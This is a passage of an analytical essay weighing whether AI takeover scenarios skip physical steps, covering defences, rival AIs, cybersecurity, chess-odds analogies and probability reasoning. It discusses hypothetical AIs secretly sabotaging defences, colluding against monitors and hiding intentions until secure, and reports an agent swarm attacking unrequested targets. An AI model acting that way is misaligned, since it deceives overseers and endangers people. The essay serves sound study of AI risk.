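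An AI with an honest-looking business would have fewer problems, because a government has to know something is wrong before it freezes an account. In *AI 2027* the question hardly comes up, since investors and governments give the AI money on purpose. Sanctions also work more slowly than the objection suggests, and Russia was still fighting in Ukraine years after Western countries sanctioned it in 2022.

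### Where the skill would come from

Another complaint is that writers assume the AI is good at handling people without explaining how it learned. For example, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei defines powerful AI partly by its ability to give directions to humans, order materials and direct experiments more skillfully than the most capable people. The definition makes clear which systems worry him, but a scenario that starts with such an AI already assumes that it can manage a workforce.

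When sceptics first made this complaint, they doubted that reinforcement learning, which trains an AI by rewarding good results, would suit social skills. People need years of practice with others to learn these skills, and many clever people never become very good at them. But companies now train chatbots partly on users' reactions, which rewards the chatbots for pleasing people. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users too much. The company had given more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but hadn't intended to make the model flatter people.

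Training can also make models more persuasive. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive. The more persuasive versions also tended to make more false claims. False claims might not matter to an AI that wants one vote or signature, but they would matter to an AI that employs people who have years to notice them.

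Managing a business takes more than persuasion. In 2025 Anthropic let its Claude model run a small shop in the company's office for about a month, while people restocked it. Customers talked Claude into discounts, and the shop lost money. A newer version did better later that year, and models have improved a great deal since, so the failure is weak evidence of what an AI could do now. But it shows that an AI has to resist manipulation as well as use it, especially if its workers can steal from it.

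This evidence makes the skill more plausible than it was a few years ago. Hiring a few hundred people under a false pretext now looks like a fairly ordinary step, but keeping thousands working towards something they would oppose if they understood it still needs an argument.

### Buterin's objection to *AI 2027*

In July 2025 Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected that *AI 2027* improves the attacker's technology but doesn't account for everyone else's. In the ending where humanity dies, an infographic shows cures for cancer and ageing by 2029 and lists tiny robots as an emerging technology by 2030. Yet in mid-2030 people are apparently as easy to infect as they are today.

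Buterin describes three kinds of defence that people are already developing. Filters, ventilation and ultraviolet lamps can remove or kill airborne germs. Sensors could alert people to an infection within hours, and others could sequence unfamiliar viruses in the environment. Better treatments could strengthen the immune system against many diseases at once. He guesses that cleaner air would cut transmission fourfold, immediate warnings to infected people threefold, and even crude improvements to immunity in the airways by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these give an 18-fold reduction, and he gives a range of perhaps 10 to 20.

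He thinks this would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles. In a population with no immunity, a person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others. Dividing that by 18 leaves 0.7 to 1, so outbreaks would shrink or at least stop growing, but dividing by 10 leaves 1.2 to 1.8, and the disease would still spread. So his claim about measles holds only towards the top of his range, unless people have also been vaccinated, which they wouldn't be against a new weapon.

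The estimate also depends on nearly everyone having the equipment. If better air reached only half of the places where people infect each other, it would cut transmission by a factor of 1.6 instead of 4, and the total reduction would fall from a factor of 18 to about 7. Still, an outbreak dies out if each case causes fewer than one new infection on average. At 0.8 infections per case, an outbreak that began with 1,000 people would end after about 5,000 cases, so a weapon that has to infect almost everyone would fail.

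Buterin admits that nobody is likely to install all this quickly in the world of 2025, but he argues that *AI 2027* describes a different world. If the strongest AI in that world can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest should be able to put lamps and filters in buildings. This objection is fair, because a writer who speeds up construction for the attacker should speed it up for everyone or explain why not.

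He doesn't expect a clean victory for humans either. His figures leave out mirror life and insect-sized drones, though he thinks neither could produce such a sudden win, and he says a full biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous. But imperfect defences might still work, because an AI that already had a powerful position would have a lot to lose, and a high chance of even partial failure might deter it from attacking. This argument is more reassuring for an AI that can get most of what it wants peacefully than for one that expects to be shut down.

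To counter AI persuasion, Buterin proposes giving each person an AI that runs on their own device and is loyal to them. People could then check a superhuman persuader's claims with an AI that is only slightly weaker. He thinks a more fragmented internet would also help, because no single source could reach everyone. Giving the whole population such an AI within a few years would be very hard, so he suggests it may be enough to equip the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the crucial decisions.

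All these defences rest on three preconditions, which he lists:

1. Local authorities that the attacking AI doesn't control run physical security, including protection against diseases and drones.
2. The AI can't hack every country's or city's defences and disable them at once.
3. The AI doesn't control the world's information so completely that nobody wants to build defences.

Buterin says security may or may not end up under local control, depending on choices people make in the next few years. He is more optimistic about hacking and persuasion than most people who expect the worst.

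### Whose AI would build the defences?

Buterin's argument needs a second-strongest AI that is on humanity's side, and *AI 2027* doesn't have one. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) fills in a part of the scenario that he and his co-authors left vague. He pictures the leading companies buying, joining or crushing their competitors during 2028, so that almost all the amazing technology of 2028 and 2029 comes from AIs that secretly work towards the same misaligned goals. These AIs have no objection to curing cancer, but they would sabotage anything that could stop them.

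Abram Demski made the same point in the discussion under Kokotajlo's post. If any one defence would block the takeover, the AIs could fail to invent it or build a bad version. Kokotajlo applies this to the personal AIs that are supposed to protect officials from manipulation. Nobody in the story has a trustworthy AI nearly as capable as OpenBrain's. China's AI is misaligned too, and American leaders wouldn't trust it anyway.

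This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it adds a step to the scenario, because the AIs now have to hold back particular inventions for years without anyone noticing. Tom Davidson, replying to Kokotajlo, suggested that OpenBrain could catch them by asking its AI for the 50 most promising defences and having human experts write their own list. If the experts came up with an excellent idea that the AI had missed, that would be evidence of sabotage.

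Kokotajlo doubts that such evidence would persuade enough people. An AI could fund many impressive defence projects and neglect only the ones that would work, and employees would argue over whether it was hostile or just had different priorities. But he accepts that things would be different if everyone at OpenBrain wanted these defences and distrusted the AI. So his reply, like the rest of the plot, depends on misplaced trust. If the people in charge remain suspicious, Buterin's defences have a better chance.

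Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts more generally that defences would arrive in time. After some people developed delusions during long conversations with chatbots, he asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk them out of it. This is a good example of how defenders can lag even when the harm is public and the tool can be built without a factory. But a new disease that infected a few hundred million people would get more attention, and probably more money.

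Buterin's defences also have missing steps. Kokotajlo challenged him to write an alternative scenario of a few pages, and predicted that he would struggle to say who builds the protective AIs, and when. The request is reasonable, because anyone who says that filters and sensors will be everywhere by 2030 has to explain who makes them, who pays for them and who persuades landlords to install them, just as a writer whose scenario includes a robot army has to account for the robots' gears.

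### One dominant AI or several

The disagreement is mostly about how many independent AIs will be among the most capable. If one AI, or a group with shared goals, is far more capable than the rest, it can choose which defences people get. If several AIs with different goals have similar abilities, at least one might help people defend themselves, and an attacker would have to beat it.

Kokotajlo says he would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the best AI, but he fears that the extra work of making an AI trustworthy would put a company more than three months behind. He thinks even a six-month lead may be too big. Davidson replies that six months shouldn't matter much when building physical infrastructure takes years.

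The earlier arithmetic on robots supports Davidson, at least for factories. A rival that is six months behind has about 60% as many robots as the leader if robot production doubles every eight months, and about 35% if it doubles every four. Neither position is hopeless, particularly for a defender. A six-month lead in research could be worth more, because the leader might invent a weapon that its rival hadn't considered.

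The technology journalist Carl Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, counts "other comparably powerful, human-aligned AIs" among the tools humanity could fight back with. That assumes somebody has succeeded in aligning a powerful AI. Lukas Finnveden pointed out in the discussion of Buterin's essay that several misaligned AIs might cooperate against humans and divide what they won. Demski added that even if hundreds of companies were training AIs, they would use similar methods and similar data, so the AIs might share the same faults.

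Rival AIs might also betray each other. Davidson argued that only one of them would have to inform on the rest, and that humans could offer it a reward backed by courts and contracts, which conspirators planning to break the law would find hard to match. Finnveden replied that people probably wouldn't offer enough, and might not be able to tell which AI was telling the truth. Another objection was that humans could never hold a superintelligence to a bargain, but the AIs would have a similar problem with one another.

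The evidence on whether AIs would collude is mixed. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident earlier that year in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, and some sacrificed themselves for the group. This shows that agents can cooperate in ways their makers never intended. It is weaker evidence that a rival company's AI would have joined them, because the agents belonged to one company and were working together.

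Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, is more hopeful. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), he argues that today's models misbehave in ways related to their task, such as cheating to finish it, rather than secretly pursuing an unrelated goal. If so, a model whose task is to monitor another model will usually try to do that, and adding more monitors raises the chance that one catches a problem. He accepts that scheming could appear as models improve, and more monitors wouldn't help if they all schemed together.

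Even independent defenders might lose a war. Kokotajlo notes that France could protect its power grid from hacking and still face an enormous robot army built by the United States and China. He concedes that a real takeover would probably be messier than the one in *AI 2027*, more like a war than a single perfect strike. He and his co-authors kept the ending simple partly to save words.

### Attack and defence in computer security

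Computer security provides better evidence about this balance than biology, because people already use AI on both sides. In September 2026 Amodei warned that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents, about as misaligned as those in the OpenAI incident but more capable, might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers under common control). He thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, and would keep growing if AI became more powerful without better safeguards.

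Taking over the entire internet would be far beyond anything criminals have managed. In 2024, US authorities shut down a botnet that had used 19 million internet addresses, and the FBI's director said it was probably the largest ever. The internet connects roughly 20 billion devices, about a thousand times as many. But police stopped that botnet by arresting the man who ran it, which wouldn't be possible with a swarm of AI agents that had no human operator.

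A botnet that size would be a disaster, but not necessarily a takeover. Most of the devices would be things like cameras, routers and old laptops, which can't run an advanced AI, so the agents would still depend on data centres. People could cut the power to those if they knew which ones the agents were using and could tolerate the disruption.

Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run. Software is insecure partly because companies make money from new features, while their customers often pay for the damage from security flaws. Many hospitals and town governments can't afford staff to install updates and watch their networks all night. Cheap AI programmers could fix flaws without taking time away from new features, and AI agents could give a small charity a round-the-clock security team. Eventually, AI might prove mathematically that widely used programs do what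 they should.

Buterin similarly predicts that a superhuman bug-finding tool will find plenty of bugs if only an attacker has it, but few if everyone does, because developers will run it before they release their software. He expects some bugs to survive in unimportant programs and in cases where people can't say exactly what they want, but not in the systems that keep people alive. He also argues that if 100 million superintelligent copies can't write secure code, they can't be as powerful as *AI 2027* assumes. His evidence for a trend toward fewer bugs is weaker than this reasoning, since it comes from a survey of bug rates compiled by an AI research tool at his request.

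There are signs of the improvement they predict. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the developers of Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, fixed more than 1,000 security flaws in a single month in autumn 2026. But a fix protects only the people who install it. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber agency, thinks attackers have the advantage for now. Defenders can't yet use AI as freely, because an AI agent's mistake could lose a hospital its records but does little harm to an attacker.

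In November 2026 the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). It said that none of the weaknesses were new and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than human ones but easy to detect, though the agency warned that this might change.

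This is good news about the attacks of 2026, but most of those seem to have come from people using cheap models and existing tools, so it is poor evidence about a swarm of much more capable agents. Preventable attacks can also still succeed, since the organisations that reported these evidently hadn't taken the precautions. And the finding may soon be out of date. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that on 1 December the NCSC described "a significant step up in cyber capability" after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test that the UK's AI Security Institute had built. The test contained no deliberately planted flaw.

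Amodei and Barak could both be right, because Amodei's warning covers the next year and Barak accepts that attackers may adopt AI before defenders do. A takeover scenario that relies on hacking therefore has to explain how the AI turns a temporary advantage into lasting control before people repair their systems. Stealing money or secrets could help, but building robots and weapons takes much longer than fixing most software.

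Barak's optimism also depends on defenders having more computing power than attackers and being able to trust their own AIs. In *AI 2027*, the government gives Agent-5 access to its systems, so installing updates wouldn't keep it out.

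## Does the case for takeover risk need a worked-out route?

Many people who expect an AI takeover accept that their scenarios skip steps but deny that this weakens their case. They say nobody should expect to know in advance how a much smarter opponent will win. *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, by titotal, cites Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles compared fighting a much smarter AI to playing a grandmaster as an amateur, and thought the details hardly worth discussing because "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent".

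Yudkowsky and Soares compare a conflict with a superintelligence to "a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing down the firepower of a modern military" (quoted in Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). The cavalry could not have named the weapons that beat them. Yudkowsky also argues that any route a human describes, including his own nanotechnology story, is only a minimum for what a superintelligence could do, because it would find something at least as good.

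### Chess without a queen

A spectator can bet on a chess champion without predicting a single move, but only because the champion has won many games and the rules allow a win. In noughts and crosses, even the cleverest player can't beat a careful child. AI has no record of successful takeovers, and sceptics doubt that a winning move exists. Chess players also start with equal pieces, whereas a rogue AI, as Understanding AI pointed out, would start without control of any manpower, infrastructure or natural resources.

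In chess, a stronger player sometimes gives "odds" by starting without some pieces, which can test how far skill makes up for missing material. titotal, whose estimated rating is about 1,100, tried this against Stockfish, a program far better than any human. Grandmasters usually have ratings of at least 2,500, and the human record is 2,882. With equal pieces, titotal's chance of winning was about one in 1.3 million. When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal lost only one game in ten.

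To win, titotal avoided blunders and exchanged pieces at every opportunity. By the usual count, a full set of pieces is worth 39 points and a set without a queen 30, so titotal began with 30% more material. Once both sides had lost their bishops and knights, the count was 27 to 18, a lead of 50%. Smaller handicaps helped much less. When Stockfish lacked two bishops, titotal won about half the games, and when it lacked a rook, only about one in 50.

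Stockfish is badly suited to this test, though, because it assumes its opponent will reply perfectly, which is a poor approach for a player who can win only if the other side makes mistakes. A separate group of enthusiasts adapted another program, Leela Chess Zero, for these games by training special versions against imitations of human players. A chess forum discussion, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, describes how Leela chooses the trickiest move over the strongest one and avoids exchanging pieces.

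The table shows roughly what rating a person needs to score evenly against these versions. The figures for a missing queen come from Kaufman's *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*. The others come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). Some of the games also gave players an extra second or more per move.

| Leela starts without | Human's thinking time | Rating for an even score |
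|---|---|---|
| Queen | 1 minute | Among the best in the world |
| Queen | 3 to 5 minutes | 2,350 |
| Queen, against an opponent without a knight | 3 minutes | 2,600 |
| Rook | 3 minutes | 2,900 |
| Rook | 90 minutes | 2,400 |
| Knight | 90 minutes | 2,600 |

In chess, skill can evidently make up for a lot of missing material. An earlier essay, *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, calculated that losing a queen would reduce a superhuman program's rating from about 3,500 to 1,500, so a grandmaster rated 2,500 should easily beat it. But in games of three to five minutes, the chess program Leela has played at a rating of about 2,350 without a queen. The grandmaster would still be the favourite, but would score only about 70%.

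How well skill can make up for missing pieces depends heavily on thinking time. In January 2025 the grandmaster Joel Benjamin played eight slow games against Leela, which started without a knight. He won two, lost one and drew five, according to the result quoted by Blass (2025) in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*. Within a day Fabiano Caruana, then ranked second in the world, tried the same handicap with three minutes on the clock and lost 8.5–0.5. Leela usually moves within a second or two, so extra time mainly helps the human.

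Even slow games leave little room for error. In Jerusalem, 17 players had 90 minutes each against Leela, which started without a rook. Leela won 18 of the 31 games and lost five. Every player who beat it had an accuracy of at least 97%, as measured by Stockfish.

As titotal acknowledges, chess can't show how large a shortage of factories or soldiers an AI could overcome. But the results suggest that people's time to respond may matter as much as their resources. An AI that people caught early would face the world's armies while still depending on humans for electricity. One of titotal's readers replied that a superintelligence wouldn't let anyone discover the conflict until it was sure to win. This differs from chess, where both players know the game has started. But the AI would then have to build up its strength unnoticed, a step that takeover scenarios tend to skip.

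### The world is not a chessboard

Kaveh, the physicist who argues that AI probably won't ever kill everyone, objects that the physical world is not a chessboard. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, similarly reject the idea that an AI would win by playing "3-dimensional chess". Unlike a chess move, which needs no materials and takes effect at once, moving enough steel to build a factory requires ships and fuel and takes weeks, and the finished factory may not work.

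A chess program can also practise. The Leela versions had played more than a million games with handicaps by December 2025, and losing a game did them no harm. An AI could not rehearse a takeover against real governments in the same way. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* quotes a warning that an AI caught in a failed attempt would probably be in a much worse position afterwards.

The usual reply is that real life offers more possible moves than chess, not fewer. Although titotal is a sceptic, he accepts that secrets, new technology and betrayal all favour the more intelligent side. There is a little evidence for this in chess itself. One person who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games kept losing to Leela without its queen, but won after about nine attempts when it lacked all its bishops and knights. With so few pieces left, the beginner could check every move Leela might make. (Those four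 pieces are also worth more than a queen, so this isn't a clean test.)

An AI also wouldn't have to be better than humans at every kind of move to win. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* argues that Stockfish understands some positions less well than humans do and still beats them.

More possible moves would help an AI find a plan, but wouldn't necessarily make the plan quicker to carry out. They would also help its opponents, who could cut cables, close ports or switch off data centres.

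### The cavalry of 1825

The cavalry comparison rightly shows that a weapon can be possible even if nobody can yet imagine it, as the guided missile was in 1825. But the modern army wins because it already has the missiles, along with the steelworks, refineries and chip plants that supply them.

An engineer sent back to 1825 with only a good memory might know exactly how a machine gun works, but would lack cheap steel, precise machine tools and smokeless powder. The knowledge would be a huge advantage, but it wouldn't win a battle the following week. With money, workshops and enough time, the engineer might be able to arm a country.

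Harms concedes part of this in his reply to the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He writes that Europeans needed ambition, teamwork, capital and labour as well as intelligence to conquer other continents. He asks which of these an AI would lack, given that it could earn money, make friends and get access to laboratories. An AI might eventually have all of them, but until then it would be more like the engineer than the modern army.

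### Routes that nobody has thought of

Harms also defends the idea that any known route is only a minimum. If AIs can't build mirror life, tiny drones or nanomachines, he says, "they could just use robots with guns". This is a more believable minimum than diamond bacteria because armed robots already exist. But it still requires a great many robots, which would probably take years to build.

People can know a good deal about what an AI's plan will need without being able to predict the plan. An AI needs working computers and electricity whatever it intends to do, and a weapon has to reach the people it is meant to kill. Evidence that these requirements would take years to meet therefore counts against unknown routes as well as known ones, though less strongly, because a technology that nobody has imagined might need much less material or time.

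### What a story can prove

Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect events to follow their story about the AI Sable, so the story must have some other use. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the book relies on such stories instead of evidence. The three founded Mechanize, which works on automating jobs with AI, and begin by noting that their critics think this work will destroy the world. For example, they point to the chapter on why AIs would develop alien goals, which has about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens and over 1,400 words about an imaginary AI called Mink, but almost no empirical research.

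Harms replies that the book also gives simple arguments, and that it devotes so many words to stories because newcomers find them most useful. He calls these stories "intuition pumps", meaning they help a reader get a feel for an idea.

A story whose steps are all possible also shows that a takeover could happen, and it can help people see where to intervene. Kraus points out that tighter security at the AI company would have made it harder for Sable to steal a copy of itself, and that tighter security at laboratories would have made it harder to start the pandemic.

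But a story can't show that its ending is likely, because the writer decides how everyone responds. In this one, hundreds of companies adopt Sable without questioning it, and intelligence agencies blame its cyberattacks on human hackers. The plague lasts for years, yet nobody suspects an AI. Kraus finds this seriously implausible in a world with such advanced AI.

### Can anyone prove the stories wrong?

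Barnett and colleagues also make the more serious charge that a theory which only makes predictions about future superintelligences is "functionally unfalsifiable". They think a theory about current training methods should make testable predictions about current AIs, though they don't demand proof that a hostile superintelligence already exists. In their view, Yudkowsky and Soares dismiss friendly behaviour by saying that an AI might behave the same way whatever its goals were. They say that by the same reasoning, a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone.

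Some readers objected when Barnett and colleagues' essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum. One argued that logical reasoning is a legitimate way to learn about the future, and that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until AIs are very capable. The reader also complained that when researchers produce such behaviour in an experiment, people dismiss it as artificial.

This dispute is mostly about what AIs would want. Many of the physical steps are easier to test, so a writer who commits to a route can be shown to be wrong. For instance, anyone can check whether robot production keeps up with the dates in *AI 2027*, and laboratories already measure how often AI-designed proteins work.

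The claim that a superintelligence would find some way to win is much harder to test than a claim about a specific weapon. If scientists proved that diamond nanomachines were impossible, a believer could name another weapon and keep the conclusion. The charge of handwaving is fair when someone defends a scenario this way.

People could in principle falsify the claim in the book's title by building a superintelligence and surviving, but that would be a reckless way to settle the question. Harms notes that the story in which humans stay in power also rests on assumptions that could fail, and the sceptics' claim that people would find some way to stop an AI is hard to test too.

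Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They concluded that nobody can prove or disprove such futures, only judge how plausible they are. That makes material conditions, such as access to chips and server farms, important, but almost none of the papers discussed any. This is good evidence that academic writers skip steps, but weaker evidence about the best-known scenarios, because the review covered only papers indexed by September 2024 and excluded the books and blogs where most of those scenarios appear.

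### The burden of proof

Bareis and colleagues quote the philosopher David Thorstad, who says that the claim of a long period of accelerating growth in machine intelligence is extraordinary and needs "correspondingly extraordinary evidence". By that standard, people who predict disaster have to make the case for it. Kraus agrees that Yudkowsky and Soares haven't settled whether a misaligned AI would succeed, but he adds that uncertainty "cuts both ways" and that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

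Thorstad's standard is about what people should believe, whereas Kraus's remark is about what risks they should accept. Someone who wants others to believe that everyone will die should supply the missing steps or explain why the argument works without them. But someone who wants to build a machine that might be dangerous should provide evidence that it is safe, even if nobody can describe how an accident would happen. Aviation regulators expect this of aircraft makers, though they don't ground every plane just because something unforeseeable might happen.

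*Takeover Not Required*, a personal opinion piece from MIRI, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, compares AI risk to computer security. Hackers might choose not to attack a large bank, but few consultants would tell the bank to rely on that. The comparison supports taking precautions, although banks have the advantage of knowing that hackers exist and roughly what they do.

The amount of proof needed should also depend on the proposal. Protecting AI models from theft would be sensible even if a takeover were impossible. A worldwide ban on some kinds of AI research would require far greater sacrifices, so a government could reasonably ask how a takeover would happen and how soon.

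The timing matters because Barnett and colleagues expect AIs to go through many stages between harmless and unstoppable, which would let developers find and correct problems. They compare AIs at those stages to Microsoft, which is hard to control but couldn't easily take over the world. Slow physical steps would lengthen this period, but people might give AIs more control during it.

### Handing over the keys

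*Takeover Not Required* argues that AIs won't have to seize the power grid or the financial system, because "humans will hand over the keys, willingly and enthusiastically". It imagines two investment firms with equally good trading AIs. One firm has a team that checks every recommendation, while the other follows its AI blindly. Once the AIs reliably outperform human traders, the second firm earns more because it can make many more trades. The same competition would push other organisations to stop checking their AIs.

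Organisations would then find it hard to stop using AI. If a hospital saved 200 lives a week with AI instead of 100, removing the AI would mean letting 100 more people die each week. The essay also argues that governments probably could not agree on a shutdown. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting off the country's electricity for two minutes as a tribute. Critics objected to the cost and danger, and President Hoover instead led a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights.

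The author acknowledges that a tribute is a weaker motive than an existential threat. In early 2020, governments that didn't particularly trust one another closed large parts of their economies within weeks to slow a virus. But people were already dying of it, whereas an AI that behaved well until it was secure might give no such warning.

This argument explains how an AI could get access to important systems without hacking. It still needs the AI to have harmful goals, and people to miss their chance to take back control. The essay deliberately leaves out how those goals develop and exactly how an AI might build an independent base. It does add, in a parenthesis, that AIs could at least use human infrastructure to start "their own independent power supply and supply chains". Building these is most of the difficulty of keeping AI running without people.

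The author admits that brief statements of the danger are as "hand-wavey" as the usual objections to them, and recommends asking "but how would that actually work?" This is a good question to ask about the power supply and supply chains.

### Losing influence gradually

People could also lose control without any AI planning a takeover. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on human labour and cooperation. If AIs could do nearly everything more cheaply, people might slowly lose the influence that comes from being needed. Harms raises a similar worry, that humans could be outcompeted, and recommends Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like*.

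This route requires no secret factory, new weapon or sudden attack, and it could happen even if robots took 50 years to replace human workers. But robots would eventually have to replace nearly all workers, because people who ran essential mines and power lines would keep some bargaining power. Voters and governments would also have to fail, over many years, to protect themselves through measures such as changing who owns the AIs or how the profits are shared. And the loss would have to become permanent to count as a takeover.

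### Numbers instead of genius

Karnofsky argued in 2022 that enough human-level AIs could defeat humanity even without superintelligence. Hundreds of millions of such AIs wouldn't need to outwit everyone or invent weapons that no human could understand, so most objections to miraculous technology don't apply to his argument.

The AIs would still have to cooperate without being caught until they had a safe site for their servers. They would also need weapons. A human army of the same size could operate these itself, but the AIs would have to build robots or find human allies.

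## How should a missing step change a risk estimate?

Finding a skipped step should change a reader's estimate, but people easily change it too much or too little. A detailed scenario can seem more likely than a general one that includes it, and splitting a claim into enough steps can make it look nearly impossible.

### Why detail persuades

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave 142 students a description of an imaginary woman, Linda. She was 31, outspoken and very bright, had studied philosophy, and cared about discrimination and social justice. They asked the students which was more probable, that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. This mistake is called the conjunction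 fallacy.

Another of their experiments was closer to a takeover scenario. In April 1982 they asked 245 students to estimate the chances of various events in 1983. Half the students considered a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and gave it an average chance of 2.2%. The other half considered an earthquake in California that caused such a flood, and gave it an average chance of 3.1%, although an earthquake there is only one of the ways such a flood could happen.

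Experts did no better. At a forecasting conference in Istanbul that July, 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, estimated risks for 1983. One group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations at 0.14% on average. Another group put the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a break in relations at 0.47%, more than three times as high.

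People seem to overrate a combination of events largely because the events are linked. When Tversky and Kahneman asked whether a man was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had one and be over 55, 58% of students chose the combination. When the heart attack and the age belonged to two unrelated men, only 29% did. In a good takeover story, each event helps to explain the next, so readers are likely to make the same mistake.

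When critics ask a writer to fill in the missing steps, the added detail gives readers more to check, but it also makes the story more convincing, even if it is guesswork. Tversky and Kahneman give the example of a lawyer who strengthens a case by guessing at the motive. They think scenarios are useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that something is feasible, but "highly misleading" as the main way to judge a probability.

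A new detail should raise an estimate only if it shows that a step is easier than the reader thought. The special economic zones in *AI 2027* might do that for someone who couldn't see why governments would let an AI build factories. The chemical spray that triggers the bioweapon only makes the story more specific. People less often mistake a more detailed story for a more likely one when they count cases instead of judging probabilities, so it can help to imagine 100 futures in which an AI attempts a takeover. The number in which it succeeds with a triggered bioweapon can't exceed the number in which it succeeds at all.

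Films and novels may also distort people's estimates, which Bostrom called "good-story bias" in *Existential Risks* (2002). Few films show humanity dying out without warning and with nothing to replace it, because that would be dull to watch. People may therefore find such an ending far-fetched and a robot invasion realistic. Correcting for the bias would mean giving dramatic scenarios less credence and dull ones more, and Bostrom thought this might raise the estimate of total risk. A sceptic can use his argument to doubt a particular scenario, but not as a general reason to feel safe.

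### How to make anything look unlikely

Suppose a takeover route has five steps and a cautious reader gives each an 80% chance. Multiplying them gives the whole route a 33% chance. If each step really has a 95% chance once the earlier ones have succeeded, the route has a 77% chance. A fairly small difference in the estimate for each step can therefore change the route from unlikely to likely.

The gap widens as the number of steps grows. A reader who never gives any step more than 90% will get at most 35% for a route with ten steps and 12% for one with 20. The result then depends more on how finely the reader divided the route than on the route itself.

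Yudkowsky named this the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example was a 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican candidate for president. A 50% chance at each stage would give Trump about a 2% chance of the nomination, but he won it. Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's explanation that Silver was probably still using his original view of Trump when he imagined the later stages. A candidate who had already survived several stages would be stronger than that view suggested.

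According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, people who have read about overconfidence are especially likely to make this error. In late March 2016, prediction markets gave Trump a 75% chance of winning the nomination. This implied roughly an 80% chance that he would win enough delegates and, if he did, a 90% chance that he would get through the convention. Someone who hadn't seen the markets might have thought 90% was overconfident.

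Later steps often become more likely once earlier ones have succeeded, because the same unknown fact can affect several of them. In *AI 2027*, an AI has to invent robots, drones and a weapon, all very quickly. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose there is an even chance that simulation can replace most experiments. If it can, each invention has a 90% chance of arriving in time, and if it can't, each has a 30% chance. Each invention then has a 60% chance overall. Multiplying 60% by itself three times gives 22%, which is too low, because an AI that has already produced the robots probably has good simulations. That raises the chance for the drones to 75%, and if the drones arrive too, the chance for the weapon rises to 84%. Multiplying 60%, 75% and 84% gives the correct total of 38%.

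Multiplying the probabilities is still exact if every step is necessary and each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Yudkowsky had also criticised Kaufman's estimates about reviving frozen bodies. Kaufman replied that his probabilities already assumed the earlier steps had gone well, and that he had left out alternative routes because he thought one was far likelier than the rest. A short argument is no safer, since one phrase may hide several steps.

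### Many routes, one obstacle

Blocking one route doesn't help much if an AI has plenty of others. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* calls a disaster "conjunctive" if it requires several conditions at once and "disjunctive" if any of several conditions could cause it. These correspond to the "and" and "or" gates of a fault tree.

If an AI has ten independent routes to takeover, each with a 10% chance, the chance that all ten fail is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. At least one therefore succeeds with a probability of 65%. (Simply adding the ten chances would give 100%, and an eleventh route would take the total to 110%. Adding is the reverse of the multiple-stage fallacy, and it exaggerates the risk whenever routes can overlap.)

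Now suppose all ten routes have a common prerequisite, such as a way to invent new machines without years of experiments, and that this has only a 20% chance of being possible. The total can't exceed 20%, however many routes there are. Each route could still have a 10% chance overall if it had a 50% chance whenever the prerequisite held, but the total would fall from 65% to 20%.

A route that avoids the prerequisite can raise the estimate more than several that share it. If two of the ten routes don't need the new machines, and each has an independent 10% chance, the total rises from 20% to about 35%. Adding two more routes that need the machines would leave the total at 20%.

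The researcher Kaj Sotala has done the most to map alternative routes. Sotala (2019), in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, discusses three ways in which a single AI could quickly become powerful:

- *Hardware overhang.* There is already far more computing power than the AI needs, so it can run many copies as soon as someone works out the software.
- *Speed explosion.* AIs design faster computers, which let them design the next ones sooner.
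- *Intelligence explosion.* An AI keeps improving its own software.

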